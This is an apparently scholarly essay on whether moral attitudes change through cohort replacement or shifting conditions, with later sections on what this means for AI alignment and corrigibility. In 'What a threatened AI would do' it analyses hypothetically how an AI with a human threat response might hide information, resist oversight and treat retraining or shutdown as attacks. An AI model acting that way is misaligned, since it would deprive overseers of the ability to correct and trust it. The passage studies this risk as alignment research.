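In March 1996, 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples, according to Gallup (2026). Support reached 40% in 2009, 60% in May 2015, just before the Supreme Court legalised these marriages nationwide, and 71% in 2022 and 2023. It has fallen every year since, to 65% in May 2026. In its early polls Gallup asked about marriages "between homosexuals", but the change of wording explains little of the rise. When Gallup gave each version to half its sample in 2006, support was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new.

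If people form their moral attitudes in youth and then keep them, as Inglehart's socialization hypothesis has it, opinion changes only through cohort replacement. Suppose that adults are aged 20 to 80, with equal numbers at every age, and that nobody changes their mind. In the 25 years from 1996 to 2021, new adults take the places of 25 of the 60 year-groups, or 42% of the population. If all the new adults approve of same-sex marriage, and 27% of the remaining adults still do, the total is

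0.417 × 100% + 0.583 × 27% ≈ 57%

The actual figure in 2021 was 70%. This calculation assumes that the people who died had approved as often as everyone else, but they were the oldest, who approved least. If only 10% of them had approved, about 39% of the survivors must have, and the predicted total rises to nearly 65%. If none of them had, it rises to 69%, the most that replacement could produce. Sampling error could explain the gap between 69% and 70%, so the 25-year comparison doesn't prove that anybody changed their mind.

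Replacement could produce that result only under absurd assumptions. Many young Americans disapproved, and even in 2026 only 78% of those aged 18 to 34 were in favour. If 75% of the new adults and 10% of those who died had approved, replacement would have produced approval of about 54%.

The answer is clearer for the shorter period from 2009 to 2018, when support rose from 40% to 67%. Over those nine years, deaths and new adults replaced 15% of the adult population. Even if everyone who died had disapproved and every new adult approved, support would have reached only 55%. So at least 12 of the 27 points came from adults who changed their minds, and under realistic assumptions they would account for well over half of the rise.

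### Do adults change their minds?

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show directly whether individuals change their minds. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used a national panel from 2008 to 2016 and also concluded that opinion had moved too fast for generational replacement to be the sole explanation. But Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, notes that most people's core attitudes change little throughout adulthood and that opinion on same-sex marriage changed unusually fast.

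Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running study of American attitudes. Between 2006 and 2014, the GSS interviewed three groups of adults, each three times over four years. With three interviews, researchers can tell a lasting change from a passing one. If people have settled views and their answers vary randomly around those views, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. If some people make lasting changes in their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does.

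One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first interview and the second. If their answers were only varying at random, about half of them, or 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. Most questions gave similar results. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and no more than 5% of the sample changed for good on any of them. They think most people have settled views on matters such as gender and family by age 18.

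Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this, because Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans endorsed same-sex marriage during those years. Support for legal marijuana was also growing, but mostly because younger generations were replacing older ones.

Many adults changed their minds about gay rights but not about many other things, which is hard for the conditional account to explain. If developmental plasticity set people's tolerance in youth, far fewer adults should have changed their minds about gay rights. If adults kept adjusting their tolerance to how safe they felt, they should have changed their minds about many other things too. Tolerance on gay rights and approval of interracial marriage also both grew through the recession of 2007–2009. Respondents had noticed the recession, since their beliefs about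 whether they could find a good job were among the answers that changed most.

The method compares people with one another, so it can't detect a shift of the whole population in one direction, which is how a facultative response to national conditions might look. Polls would still show such a shift, however. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in May 2009 to 53% in May 2011, with unemployment at about 9% on both dates.

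A four-year panel would also miss slow adjustments to a safer or more dangerous life that a longer panel could detect. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and cites growing evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions.

Replacement can't explain the recent decline in support. Only 52% of people aged 55 and over are in favour, so replacement should still be pushing support up. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), reporting on the poll for the Associated Press, describe an ongoing decline among Republicans. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 to 37% in 2026, when 87% of Democrats supported it.

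Insecurity from the high inflation of 2021 to 2023 is a possible cause, but prices rose for Democrats too. Republicans' confidence in the economy also jumped after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, yet their support for same-sex marriage kept falling. Part of the decline may reflect a change in who identifies as Republican. The rest looks more like people following their party than responding to danger.

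### Can slow change reach a tipping point?

In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017) offer a reply that keeps the emphasis on upbringing. They argue that for decades values change only as fast as generations replace one another, because people who grew up secure are a minority and face pressure to conform. Once there are enough of them, the pressure reverses. Older people who used to go along with disapproval start to go along with approval, and attitudes change much faster than generations replace one another.

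The dates fit this fairly well. Americans born after the Second World War began to turn 20 in about 1966. In the simplified population above, they made up 10% of adults in 1972, 40% in 1990 and 50% in 1996. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the GSS, shows that opposition to same-sex relations hardly changed between 1972 and 1990 and then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years. Without a tipping point, Inglehart's theory does not easily explain why opposition hardly changed in the first 18 years, when people who had grown up in postwar prosperity replaced about three in ten adults.

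But conformity should pull people towards the majority view, and the fast change began while most people disapproved. Support for same-sex marriage was 40% when it began to rise fastest. A defender could answer that people conform to their own friends and colleagues, and that most people in cities and universities may have approved long before most people nationally did. That would also explain how support could fall among Republicans while most Democrats remained in favour.

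People can conform only to opinions they hear. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* reports that opinion on sensitive topics changes mostly through younger generations replacing older ones, while on less sensitive topics more of the change comes from people changing their minds. Homosexuality used to be one of the hardest subjects to discuss. As more gay Americans came out to relatives and colleagues from the 1990s onwards, people had to react in front of one another, and many learned that someone they already loved was gay. This may have helped to start the rapid change, whatever earlier conditions had made it possible.

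A tipping point also needs a slow cause to build up the minority. Growing security could be that cause, but so could rising university attendance. Researchers could also test a prediction of Inglehart's version, that adults who grew up insecure and came to approve late, under social pressure, should be the first to change back when that pressure weakens, as it may have among Republicans since 2022.

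### What caused the liberalisation of the 1960s?

In polls, 68% of Americans said sex before marriage was wrong in 1969, but only 48% did in 1973. Deaths and young people reaching adulthood replace less than 7% of adults in four years, so most of the drop came from people changing their minds. Around the same time, Americans and western Europeans also became more accepting of divorce and women's careers, and white Americans became more accepting of racial equality.

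Inglehart attributes the change to postwar security, which had a lasting effect on the first generation to grow up with it. Thornhill, Fincher and Aran (2009) point to infectious disease, noting that the West liberalised a generation or two after antibiotics, vaccines, sanitation and safer food and water greatly reduced infection. In *Democracy and Other Governmental Systems*, Thornhill and Fincher (2014) extend their parasite-stress theory to politics and sex, arguing that people come to favour democracy, women's rights and casual sex where disease is rare.

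The disease explanation's one advantage is that it applies to sex in particular. Sex spreads infection, so it makes sense for people to relax sexual rules when infection becomes rare. But they could do so just because they know the risk has fallen, without any evolved response. Andrew Francis (2013) argued that penicillin changed American sexual behaviour by making syphilis curable. Deaths from the disease fell by about three-quarters between 1947 and 1957, and people took more sexual risks as the danger shrank.

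Other explanations involve no conditional disposition at all. The table sets the main candidates against American dates.

| Explanation | What changed, and when | What it fits | What it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postwar security | Jobs and incomes grew from the 1940s, and the first postwar children turned 20 in about 1966 | Student protest in the late 1960s | Adults who grew up in the Depression changed their minds too |
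| Less infection | Deaths fell from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 36 in 1980, fastest from 1938 to 1952 | Looser sexual rules among people born in the 1940s | Deaths had been falling since 1900 |
| Contraception | The pill went on sale in 1960, but many young unmarried women could not get it until about 1970 | More acceptance of sex before marriage | Births outside marriage rose before 1960, and the pill has no bearing on race |
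| Universities | Enrolment more than doubled in the 1960s | Younger, educated people being more liberal | Most adults who changed their minds were not students |
| Social movements | The Montgomery bus boycott began in 1955, sit-ins in 1960 and the National Organization for Women in 1966 | Which causes made progress | Similar changes came to many rich countries in the same years |

None of these conditions fits the timing closely. The birth rate among unmarried American women roughly tripled between 1940 and 1960, and the historian Alan Petigny (2004) used figures of this kind to argue that the sexual revolution began well before the 1960s. That is too early for the pill to explain it. A secure upbringing doesn't explain it either, since an unmarried mother who was 22 in 1950 had been a child in the Depression.

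The disease explanation fits the dates mainly because it allows such a long delay. Deaths from infection fell for most of the period from 1900 to 1980. If morals change "a generation or two" later, which could mean 20 to 60 years, then a liberalisation in almost any decade since the 1920s would have fit the explanation.

If adults adjust their morals to present danger, the 1960s and early 1970s should have made them stricter. The American homicide rate rose from about 5 per 100,000 people in 1960 to over 9 in 1973, riots damaged many cities, and the country was fighting in Vietnam. Both conditional explanations therefore depend on childhood conditions, and the rapid change among older adults needs another explanation, such as Inglehart's tipping point.

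AIDS is another test of the disease explanation. Gregory Armstrong, Laura Conn and Robert Pinner (1999) found that the American death rate from infection rose again after 1980, reaching 63 per 100,000 in 1995. AIDS was infectious and deadly, and the public associated it with gay men, which made it about as strong a cue as the disease explanation could have. It may have kept disapproval of same-sex relations high in the 1980s. But disapproval began to fall steeply in about 1990, five years before the deaths peaked.

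Security and disease are hard to separate in rich countries because both improved together. China would make a better test. Between 1950 and 1980 its government greatly reduced deaths from infection, while most Chinese people stayed poor and lived through famine and political terror. People born there in the 1960s should have reached adulthood with much more liberal views than their parents if disease is the cue, but with only slightly different views if security is. The World Values Survey first went to China in 1990, after a decade of fast economic growth, so the best time for the comparison has passed. Hruschka and Henrich found that government effectiveness accounts for in-group favouritism better than parasites do, which slightly favours security.

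### Why did Britain abolish the slave trade when it did?

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire. It paid the slaveholders £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Buchanan and Powell argue that Britain's new wealth and safety made the public receptive to the campaigners. If so, other rich slaveholding societies should have produced similar campaigns. The Dutch grew rich before the English did, but they never had a mass movement against slavery, as the historian Seymour Drescher has stressed. Their government gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

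The American South moved in the opposite direction. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that in 1860, as a separate country, it would have been among the richest in the world. As cotton made the region richer, its politicians stopped calling slavery a necessary evil and began to call it a positive good. The slaveholders' income from slavery explains their opinions more simply than a sense of threat does. White Southerners may also have felt threatened, as a defender of the conditional account could say, because they feared revolts like the one Nat Turner led in Virginia in 1831.

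Britain was not safe by later standards either. Life expectancy at birth in England was still under 40, and smallpox vaccination was new, so the disease version of the theory does not explain abolition. The security version could explain it only if the British crossed a threshold in the 1780s that the Dutch had not reached a century earlier.

The timing within Britain only partly fits the theory. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and the House of Commons voted to end it gradually. Then war with revolutionary France began and campaigning all but stopped, as the theory would predict. But abolition passed in 1807, in the middle of the war with Napoleon. The danger of invasion had receded after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, which makes this a little easier to explain under the theory. Campaigners had also learned to use the war, and in 1806 they got Parliament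 to stop British ships from supplying enemy colonies with slaves, presenting the ban as a way of hurting France.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown emphasises that many Britons had thought slavery wrong for decades without doing anything about it. In his account, the American Revolution turned this feeling into a campaign. The two sides accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore the country's moral reputation. Independence also took the North American slaveholders out of the empire, where they would have strengthened the lobby against abolition. Drawing on this kind of history, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning it might not have happened without a particular series of events. He takes seriously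 the possibility that a world as rich as today's could still have had legal slavery.

One argument against contingency is that several countries acted against slavery at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. These decisions were not independent, however. Danish officials expected Britain to ban the trade soon, and American and European campaigners wrote to one another. Later Britain used its navy and treaties to make other countries give up the trade. Because many rich countries followed, or gave in to, the same few campaigns, the fact that all of them have abolished slavery is much weaker evidence about the effect of wealth than it looks.

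The background of the early campaigners suggests that transmitted culture contributed to the change. Nine of the twelve founders of the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade, which began the national campaign in 1787, were Quakers. British Quakers had resolved in 1761 to expel members who traded in slaves. They lived in the same towns as Anglicans and faced much the same risk of infection and war. They differed in their religious tradition and in having a network of meetings that could turn a moral conclusion into a rule for members.

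The conditional account is compatible with a good deal of contingency. If abolition might have come 50 years later without the American Revolution, security could still have made it likely in the long run, and the account would only be unable to predict its date. But if MacAskill's darker possibility is right, and slavery could have lasted indefinitely in a safe and rich world, then security mattered much less than Buchanan and Powell suppose. Historians can't test these possibilities directly and have few independent cases to compare, so they have to use judgment to choose between them. The Dutch case is a good reason to think that wealth alone would not have been enough to end slavery.

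### Why one group and not another?

A cue such as safety can at most push tolerance up or down, so it can't by itself determine whom people tolerate. *Sexual morality* shows that in the GSS, opposition to sex before marriage declined substantially and opposition to same-sex relations collapsed after 1990. But nearly everyone still thinks adultery is wrong, and that has barely changed in more than 50 years. A general relaxation about sex would have reduced opposition to all three. Americans seem to have separated acts that betray or harm somebody from acts that don't, and decided that same-sex relations are harmless. Concern about harm may be innate, but it could lead people to accept same-sex relations only after their beliefs about gay relationships changed.

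Recent polls provide some evidence that tolerance rises and falls as a whole. Gallup found that between 2021 and 2026 the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 69% to 62%, and the share who say the same about changing one's gender fell from 46% to 38%. A general narrowing of tolerance would produce two falls of similar size in the same years. But it would not produce the 24-point gap between the two answers in 2026, since the same public, living in the same conditions, gave both.

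Inglehart (2018), in a chapter also called *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, tries to explain which morals should change. Where many children die, he argues, societies need high birth rates and enforce "pro-fertility" norms, which prescribe traditional gender roles and stigmatise sex that can't lead to children within marriage. Security removes that need, so attitudes to homosexuality, divorce, abortion and working women should relax together. This theory is better than the bare claim that morals respond to conditions, because it can be tested, but some evidence counts against it. American views on abortion changed little between the 1970s and the 2010s, while views on same-sex marriage were transformed. The theory also doesn't explain why approval of marriage between Black and white people rose, or why it rose before approval of same-sex marriage, since these marriages produce children like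 any others.

An instinct also differs from a norm, as Cofnas (2020) shows with the incest taboo in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*. A popular theory, going back to the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, holds that people evolved to feel no sexual attraction to those they grew up with, and that the taboo expresses this feeling. But the taboo applies to siblings, even those who grew up apart, rather than to childhood companions. It also forbids the act to everyone, while the instinct governs only a person's own behaviour.

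Explanations based on changing conditions have the same two gaps. Growing up in safety may make someone comfortable with strangers, but that comfort doesn't include the belief that two men she will never meet have a right to marry, or that Parliament should stop other people from buying slaves. Cofnas thinks innate preferences influence morality indirectly, by influencing what people want. People then enforce the norms they think serve their interests, and the balance of power between groups decides which norms win. He argues that conditions still matter, because prosperous societies suppress violence better and make empathy easier.

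Power and organisation would explain some choices that safety can't. In 1830 Richard Oastler, a land agent in Yorkshire, wrote to the *Leeds Mercury* about "Yorkshire slavery". His county was a stronghold of the campaign to free slaves in the Caribbean, yet children worked thirteen hours a day in its woollen mills. On any account in which concern weakens with distance from one's own group, the mill children should have come first, because they were local, English and Christian. But the campaign against slavery had been running for over forty years, with committees, pamphlets and sermons, while the children had no campaign until Oastler and others organised one. Parliament limited the children's working hours in 1833, the year it voted to end slavery.

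## If the conditional account is right, what would an AI have to be given?

An AI trained on American opinion in 1958 would have learned that marriage between Black and white people was wrong, since only 4% of Americans approved of it. People in 2090 may judge some of today's attitudes as harshly as we judge that one, so developers who want AI systems to act on human values have to consider which period's values they are copying. The conditional account seems to offer an alternative to copying one period's values. If one innate mechanism, the conditional generator, produces each period's attitudes from that period's conditions, the attitudes of an AI that had the generator could change along with people's.

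This argument is an inference from the conditional account. The AI researchers Steven Byrnes, Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Eliezer Yudkowsky have written about what an AI should take from human psychology, but none of their proposals depends on it.

### Testing the argument

Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The moral attitudes of any period are what one innate mechanism produces under that period's conditions.
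2. An AI trained on the attitudes of one period acquires those attitudes but not the mechanism.
3. When conditions change, people's attitudes will change and the AI's will not.
4. An AI ought to keep up with people's attitudes.
5. So developers have to give the AI the mechanism.

Step 1 leaves out what people learn. In Buchanan and Powell's version, an attitude depends on both conditions and culture, *a* = *f*(*c*, *k*), and the studies of immigrants' children suggest that *k* matters a lot. Suppose an AI in 1958 had *f* and a perfect forecast of American wealth and safety. It might have predicted that Americans would become more willing to accept outsiders. To predict the change in opinion on interracial marriage, it would also have needed to know that many white Americans treated Black Americans as outsiders, a fact about American history. So an AI with the generator would still need the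 cultural content.

Step 2 holds only for an AI that has seen a single set of conditions. One period's attitudes give one point on a reaction norm, and any number of lines can pass through one point. An AI that had read how people treated strangers during famines, sieges, booms and long periods of peace would have many points, and could work out the line without any innate mechanism. Only experiments can show whether language models do this. The records also need to cover a wide enough range of conditions. In the earlier example, people stop trusting strangers when about 9% of strangers are hostile. Records from places where 2%, 5% and 8% were hostile would all show trust, and the switch would not be visible in them. An AI trained mostly on text from rich, peaceful countries might miss it for the same reason.

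Step 3 assumes that nobody updates the AI. If developers had retrained it on each new Gallup poll, it would have followed opinion upwards without any theory of why opinion rose. The generator would help only with questions that nobody can ask people yet, such as how they would judge life in an economy where few people work, and with changes that the AI itself might cause. A system that recommends policies has to predict how people will judge the results afterwards, and the policies may change how they judge.

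Step 4 is a moral claim. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the technical problem of making an AI act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values. The conditional account could help with the technical problem, but it doesn't settle which values to choose. If step 4 held without exception, an AI that assessed asylum claims would have to turn away people it used to admit whenever a recession frightened voters. Most people who welcome the change since 1958 wouldn't want an AI to follow a reversal of it. They judge the later attitude to be better, and they must base that judgment on something other than the generator, because the generator produces both attitudes.

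### Having the mechanism and modelling it

An AI could have the mechanism, so that its own concern for outsiders grows and shrinks with conditions. Or it could only model the mechanism, and so predict how people's concern will change without its own concern changing in the same way.

Suppose a government uses an AI to plan food aid for a region that has taken in refugees, and a drought is coming. An AI with the mechanism would care less about the refugees as food ran short, whereas an AI that models the mechanism would predict that local people were about to care less about them. It could advise officials to send food before resentment grew, or warn them that a survey taken during the drought would record harsher views than the same people would hold in a normal year.

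An AI would only need to predict how people's moral judgments respond to their conditions to keep up with them. An AI that had the same conditional mechanism as humans might even do worse, because it would respond to its own conditions. Its computers would have as much electricity during a drought as before, so it would have no cue to change. Developers could give it signs of human hardship instead, but then it would in effect be predicting how people respond and adopting that response. An AI that only models people could be built to do that too.

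So the argument supports, at most, giving an AI a model of the innate mechanism. A case for giving it the mechanism itself needs a further premise about motivation, because an AI could understand human kindness very well without being kind, as a confidence trickster may. If developers could make an AI care about people only by giving it the drives that human caring grows from, they would have a reason to copy some of the innate mechanism. Byrnes argues for something close to this.

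### Byrnes on copying social instincts

Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, works on the safety of "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that starts out random and learns from experience, including the cortex, and a part whose logic the genes specify, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Circuits in the second part make some things rewarding, such as eating when hungry. A brain-like AGI would have a corresponding reward function, and programmers would have to decide what to put in it.

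*Intro to brain like AGI safety 12 two paths forward*, which Byrnes last revised in January 2026, describes two options. In "controlled AGI", programmers choose a specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. In "social-instinct AGI", they work out which circuits underlie human compassion and moral intuition, improve them if possible, and install them. They would then trust the AGI because they understood the process that produced its motives, even if they didn't know exactly what the motives were. Byrnes wants research on both options. He is somewhat more optimistic about social instincts, because humans show that such drives sometimes lead to altruism, whereas nothing in nature shows that a controlled AGI is possible.

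He adds that the instincts need suitable life experience to work on, so his proposal, like Buchanan and Powell's account, requires both. He thinks the instincts are necessary because upbringing does nothing for a system that lacks the drives to respond to it. For example, a wolf or chimpanzee raised like a human child sometimes still maims the person who raised it.

*Social drives 1* (2025) proposes a circuit that resembles the switch between inclusion and exclusion. In this proposal, the circuit has an innate setting for whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and its effect also depends on whether that person is thinking about you.

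| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | "Sympathy Reward": their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | "Approval Reward": it feels good when they think well of you |
| Enemy | "Schadenfreude Reward": their suffering feels good | "Provocation Reward": it feels good to pick a fight |

Byrnes doesn't connect this setting with poverty, disease or war, or use it to explain why a society's morals change. He wants an AGI to have only the top row, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) suggests fixing the setting permanently at "friend". He thinks such an AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he warns that a mind without spite may fail to simulate spiteful people correctly, so an AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. He also thinks some helpful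 instincts could be impossible to separate from harmful ones.

He also would not install sympathy alone, because an AGI that wanted only to see people feel pleasure might strap them to tables and drug them. He expects Approval Reward to counteract this, because it leads people to take pride in respecting what others want.

Fixing the setting at "friend" would not end exclusion, because sympathy can fail in other ways. *Social drives 1* lists four: someone may not notice the sufferer, may see them as a kind of automaton, may think them unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing well. Since other people's pain is unpleasant, everyone has a motive to make these mistakes. The conditional account explains exclusion by threat, but a rich and perfectly safe person could ignore a slave's suffering simply because thinking about it hurts.

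### What a threatened AI would do

An AI with the complete human mechanism would also have its exclusivist branch. Suppose it follows the rule from the trust example, with its threshold of 1/11, and thinks there is a 12% chance that the people it deals with are hostile. Trust would yield 1 − 11 × 0.12 = −0.32 per dealing on average, and exclusion would yield 0, so the AI would exclude people even though it thinks there is an 88% chance that they mean no harm. For an AI, exclusion might mean hiding information, refusing to cooperate or resisting oversight.

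The AI would not easily change its mind. If it reached 12% because it thought its surroundings were 70% likely to be the dangerous kind in the earlier example, it would need eleven harmless dealings in a row before trust was worthwhile again, and it would not have those dealings if it avoided people. If it started to hide things, people would probably restrict it, which would make them look even more hostile. Buchanan and Powell describe the same loop between human groups.

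Whether 12% is a realistic figure depends on what counts as hostility. Developers routinely retrain their systems, switch them off, and attack them to find weaknesses. The human response to threat evolved in animals that could not come back from death, so an AI with an exact copy of that response might treat ordinary maintenance as an attack. Its estimate of human hostility could then be close to 100%.

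Developers could change the threshold by changing what the AI has to lose. If the gain from a harmless dealing is *g* and the loss from a hostile one is *l*, trust is worthwhile when the chance of hostility is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 1, an AI that lost 2 instead of 10 from a hostile dealing would trust people up to a one-in-three chance of hostility, and at 12% would gain an average of 0.64 per dealing. One that counted being switched off as a loss of 100 would stop trusting at about 1%. A very capable AI would gain less from working with people, but they could also do it less harm, and if both quantities fell by the same factor, the threshold would stay at 1/11.

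Byrnes presents a related worry about power as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people behave well partly because others might catch and shame them, so an AI too clever to be caught would have no reason to be honest. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when nobody would know or mind. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. The problem is worse for the conditional generator because, on Buchanan and Powell's account, people evolved to tolerate neighbours who were useful.

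The obvious remedy is to leave out the exclusivist branch, as Byrnes would, but an AI without it no longer has the conditional generator. Its reaction norm is flat, so it would stay inclusive while frightened people became less so, and it would fail to do what step 4 required. Most people would prefer this AI, but they would then be giving up the idea that an AI should follow the human mechanism wherever it leads, and relying on a moral judgment about which half of the mechanism is worth keeping.

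### Hunger, infection and an AI's own side

Human cues such as hunger and illness mean little to an AI, which doesn't eat or get sick. A designer could substitute a shortage of computing power for hunger and malicious software for infection, but these substitutions would have moral consequences. If computing power stood in for food, the same AI might be more tolerant when running for a customer who paid for more computing power. If hostile messages counted as infection, a popular chatbot that received thousands of them a day would be exposed to more infection than any human community has known.

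Childhood is just as hard to translate to an AI. Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AGI running at 1,000 times human speed could have 20 years of experience in about a week. A trait that early conditions set for life would then depend on what happened in that week. He doubts that an AGI's childhood would matter that much, because the AGI would keep learning after release and settle into whatever suited its drives and the real world. In the terms used for people, he expects something closer to a facultative response. He still thinks childhood matters, because an AGI might take irreversible actions or alter its own code before later experience had corrected its early desires.

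He argues that if an AGI were like a human being in every respect, developers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. Since it won't be, they need a detailed theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and he describes that theory as a textbook nobody has written.

It is also unclear who an AI's own group would be. Its nearest equivalent of kin would be copies of itself, which share all of its "genes". If it favoured them, all humans would be outsiders. If developers instead used detectors for human faces and speech, as Byrnes suggests, people would be insiders and other AIs might be outsiders.

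Byrnes also notes that programmers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval an AGI wants. An AGI that wanted only its owners' approval would have a very small group, and the public would be outside it in a dispute with the company.

Detectors for human features would affect animals too. Byrnes's instinct is to make an AGI care about people specifically, and let animals benefit as much as people want them to. Such an AGI would contribute nothing of its own to the growing concern for animals that Buchanan describes, and would treat animals better only as its users came to want it.

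### Is the mechanism small enough to copy?

The rule in the trust example can be written in one line. But applying it requires knowing who is a stranger and what counts as hostile, and babies don't know these things at birth.

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because they don't know where in the network it will form or how it will be encoded. The same problem applies to the genome if the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. Turner infers that the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family, a swindler or a person of higher status. It can specify circuits for signals that arrive at a predictable place, such as a detector for cute faces connected to the retina.

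A defender might answer that everyone's concept of a person forms in roughly the same part of the brain, so genes could specify its location. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are laid out very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others.

If Turner is right, an innate mechanism can detect only some of the cues in the conditional account. Hunger, pain and the smell of decay reach the brain by fixed routes. "That tribe is planning to attack" and "immigrants bring disease" are learned thoughts, and Buchanan and Powell rely on thoughts like these when they count taught beliefs as detected cues. The mechanism's output raises the same problem, because reducing someone's moral standing requires a concept of moral standing.

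Turner and Pope argue in their shard theory that values form when simple reward circuits strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to reward. Turner doesn't discuss moral change, but his view suggests how morals could change with conditions without an innate switch. If one child grows up where strangers bring sweets and another where strangers steal food, they could learn opposite attitudes to strangers even with identical circuits. Earlier sections called this open-ended learning. An AI that worked the same way would need simple rewards and a suitable history.

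Turner's claim is far from settled. One commenter on his essay objects that learned ideas might be connected to innate responses from the start, because the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from control circuits that existed before it. For example, imagining a dangerous person with a weapon sets off ancient fear circuits. Turner granted that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts. He had earlier put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at 8%, then lowered it to 3%.

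Byrnes accepts that the problem is real but offers a partial solution. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, though not for the belief that one is hiding nearby. If another part of the brain learns to predict when the detector will fire, that part can trigger the same alarm for the belief, because seeing a spider and believing one is nearby have much in common. Danger from other people might work similarly, with rumours of an enemy coming to trigger an alarm that first responded to angry faces. This would explain how hearsay could act as a cue in Buchanan and Powell's account, although Byrnes proposes the mechanism for spiders and friends, not for moral change.

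*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* describes the innate circuits as relatively simple input-output functions that lead to moral thought only after a lifetime of learning. Even simple circuits can depend on a lot of knowledge. To connect them to an AGI, programmers would need to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI learn these concepts by watching people, after which programmers would locate them inside its network. He adds that nobody has a complete model of human emotions to check the concepts against.

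In an essay that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that unconditional niceness is easier to program than niceness that depends on a loving upbringing, because programmers would also have to design the dependence. An AI that became hostile when threatened, for example, would need machinery for detecting threats and responding to them, which an AI that was always kind could do without.

The neuroscientist Beren Millidge argues for giving an AI even less. In a 2023 essay, he claims that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict rewards, and did not evolve for its social benefits. If so, an AI might acquire it without any special circuit. In his reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes points out that the brain easily attaches different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta and dislikes tofu, so it could also learn to treat its own pain as bad and other people's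 as unimportant.

### Which conditions should an AI extrapolate under?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. Such an AI would not be limited to the values people held when it was switched on. Allowing for moral growth was one of Yudkowsky's explicit aims, so he addresses moral change more directly than Byrnes or Turner does.

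Under the conditional account, the proposal is ambiguous unless it specifies the conditions in which people would grow up further together. If the AI imagines them in safety and plenty, they may come to want an inclusive world, but if it imagines them with scarce food and hostile neighbours, they may want strong borders and strict obedience. More knowledge would correct people who were wrong about a threat, but it wouldn't reassure those whose neighbours really were about to attack.

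The AI could extrapolate people's values under today's conditions, but then a proposal written during a war would give a different answer from one written in peacetime. It could assume safe conditions, but that would amount to choosing the inclusive answer in advance. Or it could use the conditions that people would choose to live in. This leaves the choice to them and would probably favour inclusion, since nearly everyone prefers safety to danger. But frightened people might choose safety only for their own group.

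The account also partly answers an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. His AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and critics doubt that they would agree on much. If different conditions evoked some of today's disagreements, those disagreements would disappear once the AI imagined everyone under the same conditions, except where conformity can keep two societies in identical conditions at opposite attitudes. Disagreements that people had learned might also survive. The more moral differences people inherit from their ancestors, the less this argument helps.

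Byrnes objects on practical grounds that he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI want something as complicated as what an idealised version of humanity would want. He thinks he could install only simpler targets, such as those tied to people's feelings.

### Current norms and the power to correct them

A more modest approach would give an AI the norms that people hold now and make it accept correction later. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. People's norms would change first, and people would then update the AI to match. The AI wouldn't need the innate moral psychology that generates those norms, and the approach would work just as well if the conditional account were wrong.

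But the people who correct the AI have the generator too. During an epidemic or a war, frightened voters might tell it to stop treating some minority as equals, and a fully correctable AI would comply. Constitutions offer a partial model for preventing this. Sweden can change its fundamental laws only if parliament votes for the change twice, with a general election in between. Developers could similarly delay any correction that narrowed moral concern until people had confirmed it in calmer times. An AI that modelled the generator could point out which demands followed a sudden rise in fear. But the delay would also hold up reasonable emergency measures, and somebody would have to decide which corrections counted as narrowing.

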